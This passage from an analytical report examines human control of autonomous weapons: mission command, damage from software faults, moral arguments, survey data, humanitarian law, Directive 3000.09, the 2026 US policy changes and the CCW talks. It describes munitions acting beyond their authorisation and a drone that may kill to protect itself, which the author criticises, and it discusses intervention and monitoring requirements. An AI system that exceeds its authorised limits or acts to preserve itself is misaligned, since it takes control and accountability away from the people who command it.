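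Hepworth and colleagues' alternative, meaningful human command, would extend "mission command" to machines. In this philosophy, which has roots in the Prussian army, a commander explains a mission's purpose and intended result, sets limits on risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. With a machine, the commander would have to state the purpose and limits in a form it can process, specify when it must report back, check its summary of the orders, and accept responsibility for what it does within its orders. Commanders would need realistic practice with each system to learn its limitations and how to communicate with it.

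They illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches surgery.

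Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, which it probably is for an ambulance, but it would be a bad model for a weapon. A munition that extended its search area to serve its commander's purpose would be attacking where nobody had authorised it to. That would break Directive 3000.09's rule that a weapon must stop or seek operator input when it reaches its limits, and approval after a strike would come too late to prevent harm. A weapon could be free to choose its route, as the scripting trade-off suggests it sometimes should be, without any freedom over its targets, area or time.

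The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than the name suggests, because mission command relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't share it. They replace it with the commander's "functional confidence" that the machine will perform within set bounds. That confidence has to come from test results and practice, so planners still need to ask the same questions about sensors, conditions and updates.

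Their proposal describes an out-of-the-loop mission more accurately than a promise of control would, since nobody can control a munition that has no link. It also shows commanders what they must state before launch. But the choice between the terms depends partly on how narrowly one defines control. The definitions that Hepworth and colleagues review already require trained operators, predictable systems and clear accountability, as well as a way to intervene. If the new term dropped only the ability to intervene, it would set a lower standard, and commanders would need much better training to compensate.

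### Which training works?

There is very little evidence about which training makes people better at supervising weapons. The Pentagon's directive, the Defense Science Board's recommendations and the case for meaningful human command all rest on sensible reasoning and experience, not on trials that compare different kinds of training.

Some laboratory results suggest that training can reduce overreliance on automation. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare errors by the computer during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. This supports practising with failures, though the researchers thought it might not remove the risk of overreliance completely. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, in *Automation Bias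 and Errors* (2000), found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no better at noticing events that the automation had failed to report. Such teaching might therefore help an operator who approves targets more than one who watches for problems the system misses. Neither experiment involved weapons or tested whether the effect would last for months.

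Experience can also change people's preferences without making their judgments more accurate. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a US Air Force officer's student monograph, cites a survey of troops who direct air strikes. Respondents generally considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. The more experienced troops may have learned what drones do well, got used to them, or sought out drone work because they already liked drones.

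A useful trial would train two groups differently and test both on recommendations with planted errors. Suppose one group catches 60% of the errors and the other 75%. If each group saw only 20 errors, they would catch 12 and 15, a difference that could easily be luck. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 75% takes about 150 errors per group. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, each group has to judge 7,500 recommendations, or 250 per person in a group of 30. At one a minute, that is a little over four hours per person in a simulator. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the effect of the training had lasted.

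## Is it acceptable to remove the chance to intervene?

Training and careful planning can make wrong attacks rarer, but some will still happen, and a weapon that nobody can contact may carry out more of them. In the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) treats this as a safety problem, separate from law and ethics. He assumes that the weapon selects targets properly in most conditions and asks how much harm it could do when it fails.

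Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it can do between starting to fail and being corrected by a person. This depends on the warhead, the kind of target, the ammunition on board, the speed of attack, the distance the weapon can travel and the time until someone intervenes. An operator who must approve each attack can stop after the first mistake, whereas a weapon with the human out of the loop can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

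Weapons of one type run the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same one in the same way. Even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than people, many of them might fail at once. An army's weapons could fire on its own troops along a whole front, or a crisis could become a war no government had chosen.

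### A fault in fifty weapons

Suppose a force sends out 50 reusable drones, each with four munitions, to hunt rocket launchers. A fault in the latest software update makes them mistake a common type of lorry for a launcher, and each drone makes one wrong attack an hour. If a supervisor notices and recalls them after ten minutes, they will have made about eight wrong attacks. If nobody can reach them for six hours, they will make 200, stopping only because they run out of munitions after four hours.

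Fifty single-use munitions could make at most 50 wrong attacks. Scharre draws the same contrast between Harpy, which can destroy at most one wrong radar, and a hypothetical reusable drone with the same seeker. He adds that launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, because it cannot come back. But a government might send a reusable drone to patrol a tense border, and the drone could start the fighting if it fired on its own.

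Planners can reduce the damage in advance by limiting the number of drones, how long they operate and the area they search. In this example, half of the search area contains 80% of the lorries. Drones that stay in the other half each make only 0.4 wrong attacks an hour.

| Mission limits | Wrong attacks if nobody can intervene | Searching time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None (50 drones, 6 hours, whole area) | 200 | 300 drone-hours |
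| 10 drones | 40 | 60 drone-hours |
| 1 hour | 50 | 50 drone-hours |
| Quieter half of the area | 120 | 300 drone-hours, but launchers in the other half are safe |
| All three limits | 4 | 10 drone-hours, but launchers in the other half are safe |

Together, the limits prevent 98% of the wrong attacks, but they also remove 97% of the searching. The force could recover the lost searching time by sending ten drones for an hour, checking what they hit, and then sending ten more. This would take 30 waves and at least 30 hours instead of six, so launchers that move every few hours might escape. The checks would also require a reconnaissance drone or some other way to see the results.

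An average can make the danger of a rare fault look small. If a fault in autonomous weapons causes 200 wrong attacks in an afternoon but appears in only one operation in 100, it adds an average of two wrong attacks per operation. Human operators who make three wrong attacks in every operation would do more harm overall. A commander might still reasonably prefer them, because 200 wrong attacks in a single afternoon could destroy a friendly brigade or bring another country into the war.

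Nobody can be sure of the one-in-100 figure either. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Small probabilities also add up. If a weapon attacks friendly forces in one encounter out of 10,000, three million encounters would produce 300 such attacks.

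An operator who trusts the software too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, could approve strikes on 200 lorries in a row. But after each shootdown of a friendly aircraft, those crews regained control and stopped firing, which is why Scharre still values the human as a safeguard.

### Three seconds from a church

Scharre distinguishes three jobs a person may do in an attack: operating the weapon, judging whether the attack is right, and stopping it if something goes wrong. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, one crew did all three. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets set out to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. A crew member steered the weapon by remote control, using video from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording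 later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

The crew launched that weapon in good faith, on coordinates from headquarters, and their first decision was wrong. Software could have steered it at least as well, but could not have replaced the crew's judgment so easily, because a system that trusted the coordinates would have hit the church. The moral arguments differ over how much it matters that someone could still change the decision after launch.

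### Should a machine decide whom to kill?

One objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. On this view, killing a person is acceptable only if someone has judged that the reasons for taking that life outweigh the reasons for sparing it, and only a being that understands what death means can make that judgment. Software that matches a shape to a category may pick out the right soldier, but nobody has considered whether that soldier should die.

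However, soldiers in ordinary wars already kill many people without making a judgment about each one. An artillery crew that shells a trench does not know who is in it, and a soldier who lays a mine may never see who steps on it. Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, also argues that today's autonomous systems are not agents, since they run processes that people started and do not make decisions in any meaningful sense. If so, the person who launches the weapon is the one who decides to kill.

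That reply shows that a person is always involved, but not that the person has considered the victim. Someone who launches a munition to search for "soldiers in this wood" has judged a category of people rather than each person in it. Artillery already posed this problem, but that does not make it harmless. The objection is strongest when the targets are people an operator could have looked at first, and it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

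### Would better results settle the matter?

The opposite view is that lawful results matter more than who or what produces them. If weapons with operators killed ten civilians per 100 attacks and weapons without them killed four, requiring operators would lead to six more civilian deaths per 100 attacks, and the victims' families would be entitled to a justification for that requirement.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran experiments on how many drones one person can supervise, takes this view in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She doubts that control in the last moments of an attack is very meaningful when the person is stressed, rushed and overloaded with information. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation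 found 130 human errors behind the accident.

Cummings would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies such targets and responds to changes better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

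The first level is meant to catch mistakes in choosing the target. In May 1999 an American bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. Cummings thinks people have the most meaningful control over attacks on fixed targets like this when they approve the target, often days before the attack.

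Certification is very difficult in practice because, as Cummings admits, engineers did not know how to prove that such a system outperforms people, especially in new situations. In 2019 she thought that image recognition was far too unreliable for moving targets. It has since improved, but a new enemy disguise could still make a certificate out of date. A weapon could also outperform people on average but still have a fault that causes 200 wrong attacks in an afternoon, so the tests would have to consider all the weapons in use at once.

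Armed forces can sometimes have both certification and human control. Scharre gives the example of C-RAM, a gun that defends bases. Its software automatically blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and an operator checks that each target is a rocket or mortar round. If there is a working link and enough time to intervene, a well-tested weapon that someone can stop is safer than the same weapon without a stop command. Certification matters most when no operator can supervise the weapon.

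### Who answers for a mistake?

In the philosophy thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system causes a harm nobody foresaw. For example, a munition might attack a school bus because its software confuses buses with launchers in low sun on a wet road. If the engineers ran all the usual tests, the planner respected the results and the commander consulted a lawyer, each could say with some justification that they took reasonable care. Blaming the munition would be pointless, so the children's parents may find nobody to hold responsible for the deaths. If this happened often, commanders might also become less careful.

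Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that blameless accidents happen with every kind of weapon. A bomb with a broken fin may fall on a house even though everyone did their job. If somebody was careless, for instance by launching in untested conditions, they are to blame in the usual way. A government can also decide in advance who must answer for a weapon's errors and who must pay. In Technology and Society, Cummings writes that the United States shields weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents, and she wants to end this, especially for autonomous weapons.

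Having an operator does not guarantee that responsibility is assigned fairly either. DiNapoli observes that keeping a human in or on the loop provides "some comfort that, in the end, humans are accountable". But an operator who had two seconds to overrule the software controlled very little and may just be the easiest person to blame. Concern about responsibility is therefore at least as strong a reason to name responsible commanders, keep good records and hold manufacturers liable as it is to have an operator.

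### Can a person authorise an attack in advance?

Wood's article, published online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, offers a philosophical defence of Work's standard that a deliberate and informed launch decision can be enough. Wood argues against the claim that meaningful control always requires someone to watch or intervene during the attack. He thinks some versions of this demand are disguised bans. People can also exercise control by restricting where and how they use a weapon, setting its targeting parameters and tying each launch to a particular human decision. A weapon used this way is "will-extending" because it carries out its user's decision, whereas a "will-offloading" system replaces the user's will.

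Wood illustrates the idea with a smart thermostat that learns to keep his office at a temperature comfortable for him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. Wood says the thermostat was under his control even if he could change the setting only early in the morning. He failed in his duty to his colleague because he did not think ahead.

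The example explains why Wood is responsible, but he knows his office and could have found out who was visiting, whereas a planner cannot find out who will drive into a valley in half an hour. Limits set before launch can make the planner answerable for a death without giving the planner any means to prevent it. If nobody could have steered the F-15E crew's weapon away, the crew would have been just as responsible, but the weapon would have hit the church.

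How well prior authorisation works therefore depends on how much can change after launch. A munition that searches one quarry for five minutes, just after a reconnaissance drone has seen three launchers there, can still reasonably be said to carry out the planner's decision. Fifty drones that hunt across a province for six hours leave so much undecided at launch that the planner has largely handed over the choice of targets. Wood accepts that control is necessary and assumes that armed forces act in good faith. A commander acting in bad faith could set limits so wide that they ruled out almost nothing.

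### A firefight in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009 his platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

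Ramos thinks AI could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the final decision in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers try to tell which from behaviour, context and social cues. Software compares patterns and produces probabilities. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he does not expect more data or computing power to change that. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less ambiguity.

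A sceptic could use Ramos's own story against this conclusion and argue for automation, because a trained leader with experienced soldiers, air support and working radios made the wrong decision. But all of his sources agreed, so software that received the same reports might well have fired too. The episode mainly supports the kind of help he asks for, a system that looks for reasons to doubt what everyone believes.

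Ramos's claim that AI will never be able to judge such scenes is harder to support. If judging means telling a playing child from one planting a bomb, tests can compare software with soldiers, and the answer may change from year to year. If it means understanding what it is to kill someone, tests cannot settle the question, and Ramos is making the moral objection to machines that decide to kill. Software cannot yet respond to a mistake as Ramos did to his in the firefight. He told his commander at once that he was to blame, and the mistake still troubles him 17 years later.

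### What people in nine countries accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Ipsos questioned members of its online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so the midpoint is 4. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine. The table shows average ratings for three of them. It also shows average agreement, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

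| Country | Find supply routes in satellite images | Identify targets for air strikes | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
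| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

The system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. This seems inconsistent with the last column, where people almost everywhere agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone. People may have accepted the system more readily because the question described it as a defence system, or because "enemy units" made them think of vehicles. They may also hold the principle less firmly when they imagine a particular war.

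General opinions about AI predicted support for the six uses better than moral objections to autonomous weapons did. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher were, on average, 0.45 points more supportive. Moral objections barely affected support for the six uses overall, though they lowered support for the system that kills without human intervention. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. Perhaps they think it is too risky for their country to leave a dangerous technology to its enemies.

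The averages probably make the public look somewhat more favourable than it is, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to give no answer at all. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China.

### Can survivability justify less control?

The answer depends heavily on what the weapon protects. The strongest case for autonomous fire is still a crewed ship under missile attack. Scharre accepts it there under supervision, and counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have this mode. The operators of these systems are close enough to disable them by hand, which a software fault or a hacker cannot easily prevent. A mistake could still bring down an airliner, so the argument applies only during the minutes of an attack, not to routine operation in a busy shipping lane.

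Drone crews near the front also deserve protection, but a force can often protect them by moving them farther back or giving them a cable link, without letting the weapon choose its targets.

An expendable drone has no such claim. In the earlier example of 100 munitions under heavy jamming, removing the operator allowed 50 more of them to attack. At about €1,000 each, the price of a typical first-person-view drone, those 50 are worth €50,000. The same change caused 16 more wrong strikes, and saving €50,000 cannot justify killing a family. A better defence of removing the operator is that the force destroyed 34 more launchers, each of which might have killed people. The drone's survival matters only for what it then achieves, so a commander who wants less control should have to show how many lives that would save and why more drones with operators would not save them.

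The same reasoning applies to a drone that defends itself. Scharre describes a setting he calls "fail-dangerous", in which a drone that loses its communications link may attack only targets that people have already approved, except that it may use limited lethal force against anyone who attacks it. He thinks this might be justified. But it allows a machine to kill people to preserve itself, and a drone, unlike a sailor, can be replaced. Jamming or evasion would be a less morally objectionable way to protect the drone, and if they fail, the military can usually accept its loss.

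The survivability argument is weakest for autonomous weapons that target people. Scharre wrote in 2016 that their military value was "questionable, at best". Soldiers on foot move slowly enough for an operator to approve an attack, and he expected heavy jamming mostly where the important targets were radars, launchers and aircraft. The second point no longer holds in Ukraine, where jammers protect individual vehicles and positions at the front. The first still holds when a link works. Weapons limited to attacking objects also endanger people, as the deaths near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia show, but a weapon that targets people must also distinguish fighters from civilians and from soldiers trying to surrender. If jamming had stopped the ten quadcopters in the reported Bakhmut test, Ukraine would have lost some cheap drones and the chance to kill two soldiers, who might have gone on to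 kill Ukrainians. That loss would matter, but much less than the loss of a ship and its crew.

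## What do laws and military policies require?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, does not classify weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A military lawyer judging the reported attack near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters attacked everything they encountered, would start by asking who could have been in the area, what the commander knew about them, and what the commander had done to find out.

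### Four legal duties

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

| Duty | What it requires | The difficulty when nobody can contact the weapon |
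|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives, and treat a person as a civilian if in doubt | The software has to recognise doubt, and also surrender |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Someone has to make the comparison before launch, without knowing exactly where or when the weapon will strike |
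| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Nobody learns that the attack has become unlawful |
| Weapons review | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances | The weapon's behaviour depends on its surroundings and its latest software |

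The protocol assigns the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It specifies what these people must find out and avoid, but lets them choose the technology. A planner may therefore comply fully when sending a munition without a data link against a radar in an empty desert. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee compliance, because an operator who approves a target without checking it may still break the law.

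The strike on the school in Minab may be a case of failed verification. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that old information led the Maven targeting system to the school. The site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and nobody had updated the database. If Baker is right, a person's approval at the end of the process would not excuse the failure to check.

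The duty to cancel is harder to apply. Attackers must call off an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, but no one can find this out once a munition has lost contact. On a narrow reading, the duty then never arises, and a force could avoid it by cutting the link. A more sensible reading combines it with the duty to choose methods that reduce civilian harm. Under that reading, a force that could have used a weapon with a working abort command may have had to use it. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a munition may search for half an hour.

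What counts as one attack also matters. In the logging-valley example, a half-hour search around the sawmill would have marked an average of 2.4 launchers and 1.5 timber lorries. If the launch is the attack, the commander has to consider those lorries and their drivers before launch. If each strike is a separate attack, either the software makes that judgment or nobody does. The first reading suits rules that place duties on people.

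Lawyers could still dispute whether the lorries count in the proportionality comparison, because "incidental" harm usually means harm to civilians near a lawful target, not harm from striking the wrong target. But a commander who expects more than a third of the strikes to hit civilian lorries would struggle to show that the attack distinguished between military and civilian objects.

Survivability affects what the law requires because precautions need only be "feasible". Protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons, define feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". A commander could therefore argue that heavy jamming made it impossible to keep an operator connected, but the argument would be weak if a cable-guided drone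 could have reached the target.

Protecting one's own forces can also count towards the military advantage. When they joined Additional Protocol I, Australia and New Zealand declared that they understood "military advantage" to include the security of the attacking forces. On this reading, protecting a ship's crew counts for much more than protecting an expendable drone.

These rules already cover some of the cases that people cite to argue for new rules. For example, whether the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a lawful target depends on whom it supplied and how much harm the attackers should have expected, regardless of whether software or a pilot flew the drone.

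### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires designers to let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use. The directive does not define "appropriate". "Judgment" is also a broad term, because a person can exercise it hours before a strike by deciding where and when to send a weapon.

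A general human-in-the-loop rule would contradict the rest of the directive, which sets out how developers can get autonomous weapons approved. It would also prohibit automatic fire from ship defences that have only seconds to act.

Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon at each review, so any one of them can stop it.

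| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
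| Limits and bystanders | The weapon stays within the intended time and area or stops, and its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets | Someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon's reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

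Reviewers therefore assess whether a particular use of a weapon allows enough human judgment. Harpy, a drone that circles for hours hunting for radars, would not automatically fail the review, but its sponsors would have to explain how the choice of area, time and radar library keeps its attacks within the commander's intentions.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the review. Two are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might. The other two exemptions concern survivability and cover supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and occupied bases, and supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Weapons under these last two exemptions may select only equipment as targets.

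Weapons that protect people are exempt only when used for local defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks, but the exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles omits this condition. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore skip the review even if it fired at threats that left time for someone to approve each shot. This is hard to justify if the moral case for automatic fire rests on saving a crew's lives. "Equipment" may also have people inside it, such as a radar truck with its operators.

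Weapons that are exempt from the senior review, or that receive the deputy secretary's waiver of it for urgent military need, still need a legal review. If they use AI, they must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of these principles requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is close to requiring a stop button. But it does not require a person to do this during the mission, so designers could argue that a munition complies if it shuts itself down outside its approved area.

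### An order to rewrite the directive

All of this is department policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. It began to revise its approach to AI in January 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that suppliers let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use".

That order led to a conflict with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted contract changes that would remove safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

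Anthropic's restriction went further than the law or the directive, neither of which prohibits fully autonomous weapons as such. In the Pentagon's favor, an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers for military decisions, and commanders need to know that their software will remain available during a war. The arguments for Anthropic's position are that a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a model fails, that lawfulness is a weak standard for a use the law barely addresses, and that companies routinely limit what they sell.

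The refusal could not have kept autonomous weapons out of the American arsenal, because weapons such as Harpy and Phalanx can choose targets without a modern language model. Anthropic's safeguards also did not keep its software out of military operations. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the military used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and on the first day of the campaign against Iran.

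In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. A news search on 6 December found no published update. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 version appears to be the latest public text.

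The memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. Its effect on the senior review depends largely on whether officials regard that review as an unnecessary barrier. They could shorten the review without changing its questions, for example by setting a deadline for each official's answer, or they could exempt more weapons from it, which would be a much bigger change.

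Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds of military advantage. In his speech announcing the Autonomous Warfare Command, he argued that Ukraine's lesson was "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", as Vincent reported in September. Vincent reported in December that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. Neither aim requires removing the operator, because a force can adapt piloted drones quickly and build them cheaply.

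### What the Senate committee wrote

Some members of Congress wanted to put the directive's safeguards into law before the Pentagon could rewrite them. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The rules largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and included much of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The committee approved the defence bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency.

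The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would write the senior review into law and make more specific demands of the weapons:

- human operators can supervise them and intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data
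- records show what data and logic led to each choice of target

The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the June memorandum by preventing the removal of people from the kill chain. That is true only if the new requirements are strict. Putting the 2023 directive into law would not require a human in the loop, because the directive never required one. A commander could also accept "ultimate responsibility" before launching a weapon that nobody can contact.

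The demand for a way to intervene could have a larger effect. Read literally, it would bar a munition like Harpy in autonomous mode unless someone could still send it commands. A looser reading would allow any munition with a radio and an abort command, even if its users expected jamming to block the command throughout the mission. Congress could remove the ambiguity by requiring that the command have a minimum chance of getting through in time in tests against realistic jamming, but that might exclude the weapons that armed forces want for heavily jammed areas.

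The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so it was not trying to slow the use of autonomous weapons in general. It also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds. With too few testers, strict rules could lead to long delays or superficial reviews.

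The House Armed Services Committee's version, from 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves most of the details to the department. Liang judged in the summer that the Senate language faced "an uncertain path" to final passage. Both versions are committee drafts from June. Their provisions would bind the Pentagon only if enacted, and later votes or negotiations between the chambers could have changed or removed any of them.

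### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through five protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

The experts worked on a draft called the rolling text. Its December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Pentagon's definition mentions only selecting and engaging. Adding "identify" might exclude a weapon that chooses among objects a person has already identified. The draft also proposed "context appropriate human judgment and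 control" over such weapons, according to ThePrint, a phrase almost as flexible as the Pentagon's wording.

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 such countries, 66 of them parties to the CCW. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for an outright ban and described the weapons as "morally repugnant".

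The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript of a meeting to prepare for the November conference, its chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the experts had agreed on a set of elements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down". Both descriptions may be accurate, since countries can reach consensus by removing anything that one of them rejects.

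The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. By midweek, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank.

| Time | Proposed next step |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
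| Thursday evening | The same, but with all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
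| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States in the headline, but describes only Russia as holding out in the last hours. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, and parts of the account are second-hand because the meeting was closed. JURIST similarly reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

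The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument. The Swiss government called this result a "significant step forward", and the new mandate does go further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But countries will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

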